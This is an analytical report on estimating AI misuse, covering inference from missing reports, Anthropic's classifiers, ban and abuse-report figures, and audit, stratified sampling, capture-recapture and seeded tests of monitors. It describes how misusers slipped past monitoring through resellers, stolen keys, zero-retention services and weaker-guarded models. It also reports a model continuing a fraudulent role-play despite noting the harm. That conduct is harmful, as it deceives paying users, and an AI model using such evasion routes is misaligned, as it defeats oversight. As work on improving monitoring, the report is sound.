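
When s is 0.9, an absence of reports practically rules out misuse. At 0.06, it lowers the probability of misuse from 50% to 35%, and at 0.001 it makes almost no difference. *Missing data as data* similarly argues that, if people are truthful, 99% of a city's residents saying they know of no burglaries is stronger evidence that there were none than 10% saying so.

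The number of misusers matters as much as s, the share of them the provider hears about. If one in 10,000 of a model's 100 million users misuses it, the provider should expect ten reports even if it hears about only one misuser in 1,000. The chance of receiving none is about 0.005%. So at the scale of the most popular chatbots, an absence of reports would be strong evidence against widespread misuse even if reporting were very poor. Anyone who says that this absence proves nothing has to explain why s would be even lower, or why the misuse would come from only a few groups.

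That is the best argument for treating an absence of reports as evidence, and it works well for widespread misuse that people sometimes notice and trace to the model, but badly for a small number of severe cases. If ten people use a model to prepare serious crimes and the provider has a 6% chance of hearing about each, it will more likely than not hear about none of them.

In practice, providers do not know s, and using an average can be badly misleading. Suppose a provider thinks s is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.06. Putting the average, 0.48, into the formula gives a 0.8% chance of no reports when ten misuse events are expected. The correct method is to calculate the chance for each value of s and average the results, which gives 27%. The probability of misuse after no reports is then about 22%, rather than under 1%.

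A provider that hears nothing should become more confident that misuse is rare, and also more suspicious that its reporting form does not work. In this example, the probability that s is the low value rises from 50% to 61%.

In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer challenges the view that a lack of evidence is informative only when evidence was highly expected. He points out that geologists who study the distant past seldom expect to find evidence but still draw on its absence. He thinks this is justified because it gives them a framework for investigating related hypotheses. By the same reasoning, an AI provider that receives no misuse reports would have good reason to check whether its reporting forms work and whether anyone reads the messages, but not to conclude that misuse is rare before making those checks.

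### The policy dispute over missing evidence

Governments have to decide whether to restrict AI models while the evidence of misuse is thin. The dispute has been sharpest over open-weight models.

Kapoor and Bommasani (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with existing technology. As *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it, their framework has six steps:

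1. Specify the threat.
2. Assess the risk that exists without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Present evidence or analysis of the added risk.
5. Assess how hard it would be to defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

When they applied the framework to threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, they found too little research to characterise the marginal risk, but concluded that it is low in some cases.

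This is a reasonable standard. A phishing message written by an open model doesn't show that the model increased phishing, just as one patient's heart attack didn't show that rofecoxib was harmful. Open models also have benefits, which Kapoor and Bommasani say include innovation, competition, transparency and a wider distribution of decision-making power. A government that restricts these models because of imagined harms would give up those benefits without knowing what it gained.

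Kapoor and Bommasani's finding that research is insufficient counts against any confident claim about the risk, including the claim that it is low. Yet others have turned the call for evidence into an argument against regulation. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, published an essay entitled "Base AI policy on evidence, not existential angst".

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect risks that are hard to measure. It points out that the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. If evidence is missing because nobody has collected it, the paper says, regulation should first aim to collect it.

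The formula for expected reports supports much of their case. Documented harm depends on s as well as on misuse, so a government that waits for documented cases will act latest on the harms that are hardest to notice or trace. Developers of open-weight models have no conversations to search, so a lack of documented harm from these models is weak evidence that no harm occurred, unless the harm would have been widespread or conspicuous.

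But people can also take the argument from missing measurement too far. If they blame poor measurement for every absence of evidence, no record, however long and clean, could count in a model's favour. They should be willing to say which harms we would know about by now if they had happened. Likewise, those who want documented harm before any restrictions should say how they would expect to learn of it.

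The two sides have since moved closer on part of this. In a 2025 article in Science, Bommasani and 19 co-authors wrote that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should speed up the production of evidence. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025), which cites both that article and the paper by Casper and his co-authors, proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, help establish what scientists agree on. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell would presumably welcome more research, but neither proposal settles what governments should do before the results arrive.

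Whether to restrict a model now or measure misuse first depends on the harm each mistake would do, as well as the probability of misuse. A government can lift an unnecessary restriction, although it cannot recover the work that people would have done in the meantime. A developer cannot withdraw a dangerous open-weight model from everyone who has copied it. If a model might help someone cause mass deaths, even a small probability can justify restrictions before anyone has documented a case. Measuring first makes more sense for a model that might produce slightly more convincing spam, since a mistake would do limited damage and the evidence would come fairly quickly.

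## Anthropic's monitoring of Claude: what a provider sees and what its counts mean

Besides receiving outside reports, Anthropic searches conversations with Claude for misuse and publishes figures on the results. It banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, but in September 2026 it reported almost no misuse of its newest models, and neither figure is a misuse rate.

### How Anthropic looks for misuse

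Anthropic first checks for misuse while people are using the model, through classifiers. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes these as versions of Claude instructed or trained to recognise particular violations. Several can run at once, each detecting a different kind of harm. On its own apps, Anthropic also compares uploaded images with databases of known child sexual abuse material. For its more capable models, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further measures against chemical and biological weapons, including monitoring after the event and manual vetting of customers who want an exemption from the classifiers.

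Anthropic also looks for signs of misuse in account data. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The report describes how Anthropic uses metadata to find accounts that belong to proxy services, which pass on requests from people in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The company can ask the holder of a suspicious account to prove their identity, and it bans accounts that fail the check.

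Human investigators put these clues together. In May 2026 a classifier blocked requests for help with a grant application to study mutations that could make the chikungunya virus more dangerous. Although the classifier had stopped every exchange, investigators looked further because the work was to take place at a military research institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists covert access to Claude from countries that Anthropic does not serve. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the platform's operator was back within days.

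Even a provider with logs sometimes needs an outside report to find misuse. Anthropic first identified a Russian propaganda operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. The operation had been using Claude to write material for a local radio station.

Anthropic can read what a user asks Claude but often cannot see what the user does with the answer. A drug regulator has the opposite problem, because it learns that a patient fell ill and has to work out whether a drug was responsible. Anthropic may discover a propaganda campaign while the organisers are still planning it, but once they publish the material, the company has to rely on public reporting and other companies' data. Most of the propaganda it found drew little or no genuine interest, so a count of such campaigns is mainly a count of attempts.

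### What the monitoring can miss

A China-based app studio used Claude for a fraud that no single conversation revealed. It ran more than 20 dating apps and advertised them as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas talking to at least 25,000 people, who had to pay for more messages after using up a quota. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-play or companion app. In a few of the exchanges that Anthropic sampled, the model's written reasoning mentioned the harm, but the model continued the role-play. Recognising the fraud required connecting the conversations with how the studio sold the apps.

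Finding such patterns requires stored conversations, which some contracts rule out. Under zero data retention, the provider does not keep a customer's prompts and outputs. If a customer chooses this setting on Amazon's cloud platform, Amazon neither stores the requests nor shares them with the model's developer. A classifier can still check each exchange as it happens, but Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that this is not enough to detect the most sophisticated misuse, which people can spread over many sessions and accounts. The chikungunya platform used a zero-retention service to hide its content.

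Resellers make it hard to tell who sent a request. One account used to help write a grant application about orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, belonged to a reseller with more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together, those customers exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. Anyone judging the account as a whole would be judging all of their requests together.

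Someone who steals a customer's API key, the code that lets a program use Claude, appears to be that customer. Anthropic describes a hacktivist who attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen keys, so the attacks were mixed with the owners' legitimate use. Thieves also target ordinary logins. Zorz (2026) reported in *Anthropic locks out Claude users after infostealers hijack login sessions* that the company had begun locking people out of accounts that malware had compromised.

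People can also divide a harmful project between several companies' models. The dating apps used Claude for conversation and other companies' models to make profile pictures and to help the real people the studio had hired write replies. The chikungunya platform used a competitor's model for requests that Claude would refuse. Each provider sees only its own part of the project, and the one with the strictest safeguards may see the least suspicious part. In Mali, a customer used Claude to build a national surveillance system that runs on local models, so the finished system kept working after Anthropic banned the account.

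A harmful request can be identical to a harmless one. Two researchers used Claude for work on venoms and toxins that could have led to either medicines or weapons. Anthropic had designed its biological classifier to stop novices from making known weapons, and most of this work passed through it. The company eventually banned both accounts for using Claude from unsupported regions, not for the research. Anthropic says that people who state a harmful purpose openly are often not very sophisticated. The cases a provider finds may therefore over-represent unsophisticated users.

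### Banned accounts

Anthropic publishes enforcement figures for each half-year. Its February 2025 figures cover the second half of 2024, and later rows of the table come from its August 2025, January 2026 and July 2026 updates.

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Bans overturned | Stated grounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | Usage Policy |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | Usage Policy |
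| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | Usage Policy, consumer and commercial terms, regional policy |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | Usage Policy, consumer and commercial terms, regional policy |

The number of bans fell by more than a third between the first two periods and later rose, but misuse of Claude did not necessarily change in the same way.

Some of these bans do not involve misuse as defined here. A student who uses Claude for homework from an unsupported country breaks the regional policy but harms nobody. Anthropic does not break down the total by reason for the ban, so outsiders cannot exclude such cases. Even a breakdown could mislead, since the two toxin researchers would count as regional violations.

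The wider grounds do not obviously explain the jump to 11.4 million bans, because they already applied to the previous half-year's 1.45 million. Anthropic may have enforced its regional policy much more strictly in 2026. It describes several large networks of fraudulent accounts that Chinese AI developers used, but those whose size it gives total only about 12,000. The published figures do not show where most of the 11.4 million came from.

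Faster enforcement can also increase the number of bans. Suppose a reseller always keeps ten accounts running and replaces each one as soon as Anthropic bans it. If Anthropic takes a month to find each account, it will ban about 60 in half a year; if it takes a day, about 1,800. There is still only one reseller, and its customers probably get less done. The count can also understate the number of people cut off, because a dozen may share one reseller account.

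Appeals give some information about mistaken bans. Anthropic overturned about 3% of appealed bans in the second half of 2025 and about 11% in the first half of 2026. Its decisions may have become less accurate, different people may have appealed, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. The 42,000 overturned bans are 0.4% of all bans, but the true share of mistaken bans may be higher. An appeal is a kind of voluntary report, and innocent users may not bother to send one, just as doctors do not report most drug reactions.

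To calculate a misuse rate from bans, Anthropic would need to count the bans for misuse and divide by the number of accounts in use. It would then have to correct for mistaken bans and for misuse that its monitoring did not flag.

### Reports of child sexual abuse material

Anthropic reports child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which collects such reports in the United States. Anthropic counted 421 "pieces of content" in the second half of 2024, 613 in the first half of 2025 and 5,005 in the second half of 2025. For the first half of 2026, it instead gave a total of 15,079 "reports".

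The unit changed between the two counts, so they don't show a 25-fold rise in a year. One report may cover several images, so the number of pieces of content could have risen more than 25-fold.

The detection method also changed. Until mid-2025, Anthropic described only hash matching, which compares a code computed from an uploaded image with the codes of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot recognise an image that is not yet in a database. Anthropic's next update, in January 2026, also mentioned classifiers, which can flag new images.

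The new classifier accounts for only a small part of the increase. In the first half of 2026 it led to 2,018 reports, or 13% of the total. Hash matching led to 12,614, about 20 times the 613 pieces of content it had found a year earlier. Another 193 reports concerned offences such as grooming and trafficking. These categories add up to 14,825, leaving 254 reports unexplained.

Hash matches could have risen because more people were uploading abuse images, but also because Claude had more users, people uploaded more images of every kind, or the databases had grown. A rate per million uploaded images would rule out some of these explanations. The classifier's 2,018 reports show that hash matching alone misses a substantial number of cases. Earlier totals probably missed such cases too, though nobody can tell how many.

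### What the published cases can show

Anthropic wrote that the cases in its September 2026 threat report are the most notable and novel activity it has found and "aren't typical misuse". They include nine influence operations, six weapons cases and five cases of biological research. These counts therefore don't show that influence operations are almost twice as common as dangerous biological research.

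Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no private company had published evidence of possible misuse of its platform for developing biological weapons before Anthropic published its five cases. A count of public cases would therefore rise from zero to five, partly because a company had decided to publish them.

Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, noted that Anthropic gave no broader figures on the scale of the misuse it detects. He also wrote that Anthropic analyses several campaigns in more depth than OpenAI does in similar reports, and adds technical details that security teams can use. Earlier in 2026, Google published a tracker on illicit distillation, in which a developer secretly trains its own model on the outputs of another company's model. Because the companies choose different subjects and levels of detail, comparing their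 published case counts would mostly measure their publishing habits.

Anthropic came closer to active surveillance when it searched 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial. It found about 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable potential for both good and harm.

This search is more informative than a set of striking examples because it covered a chosen group over a fixed period. But calculating a rate would also require knowing how many accounts or conversations Anthropic searched. Most of the 35 efforts were not misuse in the sense used here, even if the scientists had evaded the regional restrictions. The count also can't be multiplied by 12 to get a yearly total, because a research project can last for many months and the next search would probably find many of the same ones.

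A provider's misuse figures depend heavily on what it counts. The dating-app fraud was one operation with more than 20 apps, 4,700 personas, 25,000 targets and about 2.36 million messages from Claude. If Anthropic published misuse per million messages, this one studio could dominate the figure for April, but if it published the number of operations, the studio would count the same as one person running a small scam.

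### The study of 832 banned accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each user's actions to a standard catalogue of attack techniques and gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. The share of accounts that scored medium or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second.

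The study cannot provide a misuse rate. Guru and colleagues chose these accounts from a larger set of banned accounts because they had enough detail about them, and they do not say how many accounts or conversations Anthropic monitored. In the second half of 2025 alone, Anthropic banned over 1,700 times as many accounts as the study covers, counting bans for all reasons.

The study also cannot show whether cyber misuse is increasing. Guru and colleagues write that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but their main evidence is that a larger share of the accounts was risky. They acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to that increase.

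In principle, better detection could explain the whole change. Suppose 1,000 low-risk accounts and 500 riskier ones misuse Claude in each half-year. At first Anthropic catches 10% of each group, so its sample contains 100 low-risk accounts and 50 riskier ones, and the riskier share is 33%. If it then catches 25% of the riskier accounts and still 10% of the others, the riskier share rises to 56%, although the attackers have not changed.

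Guru and colleagues think the change is partly real, because in the second half of the year attackers more often asked for help with work inside networks they had already broken into. Several operations in the September threat report were of this kind, which fits their view, but a better monitor would also find more of them. Anthropic has since used the study to adjust its classifiers towards the riskiest users, so its next sample may contain more of these users even if attackers behave as before.

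### Almost no cases on Fable and Mythos

During the period covered by Anthropic's threat report, the company introduced a much more capable class of models, called Mythos. It showed the first one to a small group of partners in April 2026. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic launches derivative version of Mythos model with Claude Fable 5* reports that several hundred organisations later received access. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use. It has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) says it passes certain high-risk requests to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

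According to Anthropic, only one misuse case in the report, a case of illicit distillation, involved Fable or Mythos-class models. This covers only the cases the company chose to publish, so it could be true even if someone had used Fable for an unremarkable fraud. Anthropic also wrote that it had found "no malicious activity" on these models, which is a broader statement, but it appears in the section on cyberattacks.

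Safeguards probably explain part of the result, and there is direct evidence that they drove at least one determined user away from Fable. The Chinese AI developer Zhipu tried to use Fable to improve its own model's hacking abilities, but Fable's safeguards degraded the results, so it gave up on Fable. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they thought those had weaker safeguards.

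The Decoder reports that Fable's new classifiers cover only cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, so they cannot explain why Anthropic reported no fraud, propaganda or surveillance on Fable. People doing those things may not have needed Fable, because older models could already write convincing dating messages. The price may also have put them off, since subscribers had to pay for Fable with usage credits from 23 June.

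The safeguards could also affect how investigators classify a case. If someone asks Fable for help with an attack and Opus 4.8 answers, investigators might record the case as misuse of Opus. Anthropic said at launch that Fable's safeguards affected fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure doesn't measure attempted misuse either, because Anthropic had tuned the safeguards to be cautious and they also caught harmless requests.

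The absence of Mythos cases is more likely due to restricted access than to classifiers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* states that Mythos 5 does not include Fable's classifiers. The threat report describes a Russian-speaking criminal who tried more than a dozen ways to reach an unreleased Claude model, all of which failed.

But the restrictions did not keep everyone out. SiliconANGLE (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that members of a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. They had reportedly used it regularly since, though not for cyberattacks, and Fortune (2026) reported that they still had access. Anthropic said it was "investigating a report" of unauthorised access, which suggests it learned of the group from outside. The group may have done no harm, so the case does not contradict Anthropic's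 statement, but people with worse intentions might have escaped notice in the same way.

Fable was also available for less than 12 weeks of the nine months that the threat report covers. Suppose a model with the same safeguards and as much use as Opus would produce ten publishable cases in nine months. In 12 weeks, it would produce about three on average, with about a 5% chance of producing none. If Fable had only a fifth of Opus's use, the average would fall to 0.6 and the chance of no cases would rise to 55%. Anthropic knows how much people used each model, so it could do this calculation with real numbers.

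Anthropic may also have missed some cases, though it could detect misuse of Fable more easily than misuse of its older models. Since 9 June, Anthropic has kept conversations with Mythos-class models for 30 days, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. The rule covers customers who otherwise have zero data retention, although Anthropic has since exempted some of them. It did not apply to older models. Still, a careful user could spread a project over several months, and investigators may not have found misuse from late August before the report came out on 10 September.

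These figures would help to separate the explanations:

| Possible explanation | Figures that would help to test it |
|---|---|
| Safeguards prevented misuse | Blocked attempts per million conversations, and whether the same users then moved to other models |
| Few people had access | The number of Mythos users, and how often Anthropic found unauthorised ones |
| Fable had too little use | Conversations and confirmed misuse on Fable and Opus over the same weeks |
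| Anthropic missed cases | The results of a random audit, the share of use without stored logs, and the usual delay before Anthropic detects misuse |

Even without these figures, the near-absence of cases is fairly good evidence that people did not use Fable for obvious cyberattacks on a large scale in its first 12 weeks. Anthropic was looking for such attacks, had stored most of the relevant conversations and had found similar operations on its other models. The near-absence is much weaker evidence against misuse by a few careful attackers, and it does not show how much the safeguards contributed.

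Anthropic does not appear to have disclosed any further misuse of Fable or Mythos by October 2026. This is only weak evidence that there was none, because Anthropic publishes its threat reports irregularly. Reports appeared in March, August and November 2025, and the next came ten months later, in September 2026.

Future reports may be harder to interpret. The Stack reported that with Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced a system that lets business customers keep stored conversations in their own cloud accounts. OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month earlier. Anthropic's software will still search these conversations for misuse, but it will send any warnings to the customer, whose staff can review them instead of Anthropic's. Until the system is ready, eligible customers can use Fable with zero data retention. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* confirms that other customers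 must still accept 30 days of storage to use Fable 5.1.

The new system is a reasonable compromise for banks and hospitals, which often cannot let outsiders read their records. Their own staff may also be better at judging whether a strange request was part of someone's job. But Anthropic may learn of some confirmed misuse only if the customer reports it, and a company whose employee has misused the model may prefer not to.

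## Checking the monitor: how to estimate the misuse it misses

A provider that searches its own conversations for misuse, as Anthropic does, still has to find out how much it misses. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations, of which 100 are misuse. Recall is the share of real misuse that the monitor flags, so at 90% recall it flags 90 of the 100. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags, so at a rate of 1% it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are real misuse, here 90 out of 10,089, or 0.9%.

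More than 99% of the flags are therefore false alarms, even though the monitor correctly classifies 99% of harmless conversations. A provider that published all its flags as misuse would overstate the amount of misuse a hundredfold. If it published only the 90 cases its reviewers confirmed, the count would be close to correct, but the provider could not know that without knowing the monitor's recall.

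### From flagged conversations to a misuse rate

The flagged share of conversations mixes real misuse with false alarms:

flagged share = recall × misuse rate + false-positive rate × (1 − misuse rate)

Rearranging this gives the misuse rate:

misuse rate = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate)

This is the Rogan-Gladen estimator, published in 1978 for imperfect medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to AI models that grade the output of other models. In the example, the monitor flags 1.0089% of conversations. Subtracting 1% and dividing by 89% gives 0.01%, the true rate of 100 cases in a million.

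The answer is right only because the example assumes the provider knows the false-positive rate exactly. If the provider believed the rate was 0.99% instead of 1%, the formula would give about 212 cases, more than double the true number. If it believed the rate was 1.01%, the estimate would fall below zero. Negative estimates are a known weakness of the method, described in *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024). To measure a false-positive rate of 1% to within 0.01 percentage points, reviewers would need to check about 3.8 million harmless conversations, nearly four times as many as the example contains.

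Pinterest has the same problem when it estimates how often its users see posts that break its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if one view in 1,000 is of a violating post and the false-positive rate is 0.1%, about half the apparent violations are false. When violations are rare, labelling errors mostly push the measured rate up. Pinterest therefore treats a sudden rise as suspect until experts have checked the posts that contributed most to it.

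An AI provider can avoid most of this trouble by having people review the flagged conversations, then dividing the number of confirmed cases by the monitor's recall. Here, 90 ÷ 0.9 again gives 100. If recall were really 80%, the answer would be about 113, so an error of ten percentage points in recall changes the estimate less than an error of a hundredth of a point in the false-positive rate. However, reviewers have to read about 10,000 flagged conversations to find 90 cases. The provider also has to get the recall from another source, because flagged conversations contain no information about the misuse that the monitor didn't flag.

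No formula can correct a monitor that flags nothing. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, looked for service faults, not misuse, in a chatbot that takes food and drink orders. An automatic check passed all 100 test conversations in one batch, but people who read them confirmed 23 distinct faults. In a later set of 220 conversations, the AI model that graded the chatbot noted a suspected fault in 125. The notes had no effect, because the developers had set up the check to fail a conversation only if the chatbot crashed, gave no reply or broke a few fixed rules. A provider whose monitor reports no misuse should find out whether the monitor could have reported any.

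### Reading conversations that nobody flagged

The most direct way to look for missed misuse is a random audit, in which reviewers closely read a random sample of conversations, including ones that no monitor flagged. In the example, about 990,000 conversations went unflagged, and ten of them were misuse. If reviewers read 20,000 of the unflagged conversations at random, they have an 82% chance of finding no misuse.

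By the 3/n rule, finding no misuse in 20,000 conversations gives an upper limit of 0.015% on the misuse rate. In 990,000 conversations, that limit allows about 150 missed cases, more than the 90 the monitor caught, so the monitor's recall could be as low as 38%. To bring the limit down to ten missed cases, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 conversations and find no misuse.

If the audit found one case, the best estimate would be about 50 missed cases, with a 95% interval from about one to nearly 280. The audit is still worth doing because it rules out thousands of missed cases, but it cannot show that recall is high when misuse is rare.

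The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they read it. A single conversation from the dating-app fraud on Claude would have looked like ordinary role-play. Reviewers would be more likely to notice such a fraud if the provider let them read everything in each sampled account, but they would then learn far more about each account holder.

### Reading more of the riskier conversations

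Stratified sampling makes better use of the reviewers' time. The provider divides the conversations into groups, samples some groups more heavily than others, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose a rough risk score puts 10,000 of the unflagged conversations in a high-risk group, which contains eight of the ten missed cases. Reviewers read all of these and another 10,000 from the 980,000 in the low-risk group. They find at least eight cases, whereas a simple random audit of the same size would probably find none. In the estimate, each case from the high-risk group counts once, while any case from the low-risk group counts 98 times because reviewers read only one in 98 of those conversations.

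Stratified sampling works well for misuse that raises the risk score somewhat, but it leaves the provider less certain about misuse that looks entirely innocent. If reviewers find nothing in their 10,000 low-risk conversations, the 3/n rule still gives an upper limit of about 290 missed cases there, roughly twice the limit from the simple audit.

Pinterest has used a similar method every day for over a year. A post's chance of being sampled depends on how many people saw it and on a risk score, but even the lowest-scoring posts can be chosen. An AI model then labels the sampled posts, which Dobi and colleagues say costs less than a tenth as much as human review. They check its labels against the majority verdict of human reviewers. Across different kinds of violation, the measured rate was only weakly correlated with the number of confirmed user reports, so on Pinterest, at least, user reports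 have been a poor guide to how much harmful material people see.

An AI provider would find such sampling harder to justify than Pinterest would, because people mostly post on Pinterest for others to see but expect their conversations with a chatbot to be private. A random audit exposes the conversations of people who have given no reason for suspicion. Stratified sampling can find the same number of cases with less reading, but it would select conversations about sensitive subjects disproportionately often, so a stranger would be more likely to read the questions of a nurse asking about overdoses or a programmer asking about network security.

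### Clio and later tools

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe an early attempt to study conversations without having people read them. Anthropic built Clio to work in these steps:

1. An AI model summarises each conversation and leaves out private details.
2. The system groups similar summaries together.
3. It discards groups that come from too few conversations or accounts.
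4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group.
5. Another check removes any description that contains private information.

Analysts see the descriptions and the size of each group. In a test on 19,476 invented conversations, Clio identified the correct broad topic 94% of the time. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a provider could afford to run such a tool often.

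Anthropic used Clio to look for mistakes in its safety classifiers. A model rated each conversation in a random sample by how concerning it was, and the researchers compared each group's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit material. They flagged 60% of the conversations in a group about writing extreme sexual and violent novels, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with job applications, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information.

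These percentages don't measure recall, because some conversations in the groups may have broken no rule. The researchers also treated the model's ratings as correct, though the model could miss the same things the classifiers miss. Still, a provider can use the comparison to find where its monitor is probably weak, without anyone reading thousands of private conversations.

Clio is much less suited to rare misuse. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot prove a behaviour is absent and is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If the ten missed cases in the example concerned ten different subjects, they would not form a group. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. This makes Clio more useful for catching misuse but removes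 much of the privacy protection.

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* (2026), three research teams each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations and received only the grouped results. Anthropic withheld or edited the groups that described how people had got around its safeguards, less than 5% of the groups in each study. That was a sensible precaution, but outsiders might have learned the most about what the monitoring misses from those groups.

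Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains that the studies left out conversations from business customers and people using Claude through its API. It also warns that the group descriptions can exaggerate harm. If researchers ask the model to name a problem in every conversation, it will name one even where nothing is wrong, which could make misuse appear to be everywhere. The researchers would find this mistake hard to spot because they cannot read the conversations.

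Researchers disagree about how private these tools are. A team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the three studies, and failed. But in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted medical details from up to 65% of the invented conversations they targeted in a local copy of Clio.

Google's tool, Urania, offers a stronger guarantee called differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published results. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg et al., 2026) used Urania to study how people make images with Google's Gemini. It covered 2.1 million conversations and dropped every group with fewer than 50. This works well for studying ordinary use, as the paper did, but results that no single conversation can noticeably change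 cannot reveal a single case of misuse. A provider could use such a tool to estimate how common a widespread kind of misuse is, but would still have to examine individual conversations to find rare and severe cases.

### Comparing two monitors

A provider with two monitors can estimate how much misuse both have missed. Suppose that, after reviewers have removed the false alarms, one monitor has found 60 cases and the other has found 50 in the same conversations, and that 30 cases are on both lists. The second monitor found half of the first monitor's 60 cases. If it also found half of all the misuse, its 50 cases imply a total of 100:

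total = 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

The two monitors found 80 different cases between them, so about 20 remain undetected. This method is called capture-recapture. Ecologists use it to count animals such as fish: they catch some, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch is marked. Chance alone gives the estimated total of 100 cases a range of roughly 85 to 115.

The method assumes that a case found by the first monitor is no more likely than any other to be found by the second. This is seldom true of misuse, because blatant requests are easy for both monitors to detect. Suppose there are 200 cases, 100 of them obvious and 100 subtle, and each monitor finds 80% of the obvious cases and 10% of the subtle ones. Each finds 90 cases and, on average, 65 of those are also found by the other monitor. The formula then gives a total of about 125, which is 75 too low.

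The error is worse if neither monitor can recognise any of the subtle cases. Each then finds 80 cases, and they share 64. The formula gives exactly 100, which is the number of obvious cases, and nothing in the data shows that another 100 exist. Adding a third monitor built in the same way would produce the same wrong estimate.

The estimate can also be too high. If one monitor specialises in fraud and the other in malware, they may flag hardly any of the same cases, and the formula will greatly overestimate the amount of undetected misuse. A provider should therefore compare monitors that look for the same kind of misuse but use different evidence, such as conversation text and payment patterns.

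Cases discovered by outsiders make an even better comparison. Suppose banks and police trace 20 frauds to a provider's model, and the provider finds that its monitor had already flagged five of them. That suggests a recall of about 25% for this kind of fraud, even though 20 reports are far too few to show how common the fraud is. The true recall may be lower, because criminals who leave enough evidence to be traced may also be careless in what they type.

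### Planting known cases

In a seeded test, someone plants known cases of misuse and counts how many the system catches. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024) ran one at the University of Reading in the summer of 2023 and described it in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*. They created accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted 63 sets of exam answers written entirely by GPT-4, an OpenAI model. These made up about 5% of the submissions in five undergraduate psychology modules. Students took the exams at home, and the markers did not know about the experiment.

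The markers flagged four of the 63 submissions for any kind of suspected misconduct, so 94% went undetected. Only two of the four flags mentioned AI. The AI's answers also scored about half a degree class higher on average than the real students' answers.

With only 63 planted submissions, the markers' true recall could plausibly have been from about 2% to 15%. Scarfe and colleagues think 6% is probably too high, because they submitted the AI's text unedited and a cheating student would probably change it. But the university's exam software had no built-in AI detector, and the markers had received only standard guidance on misconduct, though some ran suspicious answers through online detectors. A department that trained its markers to spot AI text might have done better.

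The experiment's great strength is that it tested the whole process under normal conditions. A submission counted as detected only if a marker was suspicious enough to report it. Debriefings showed that nearly all the markers knew AI was a threat to exams, so a survey of their awareness would have been far more reassuring. But the experiment could not show how many real students had cheated, because the researchers had no way of knowing whether a marker's suspicion about a real student's work was correct.

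People's ability to recognise AI does not seem to have improved since then. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) had participants chat with a person and an AI system at the same time and decide which was which. Given suitable instructions, three current systems passed as human at least half the time, so the participants did no better than chance. The chats were short, and a marker who knows the course has more to go on, but the result still gives universities little reason to rely on markers' unaided judgement.

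An AI provider could plant simulated misuse among its real conversations without telling its reviewers which cases were invented. If it planted 200 cases and the system caught 150, recall would be 75%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 81%. That estimate is far more precise than one from reading 20,000 random conversations. If reviewers had confirmed 90 real cases, the provider could estimate the true number of real cases at 90 ÷ 0.75, or 120.

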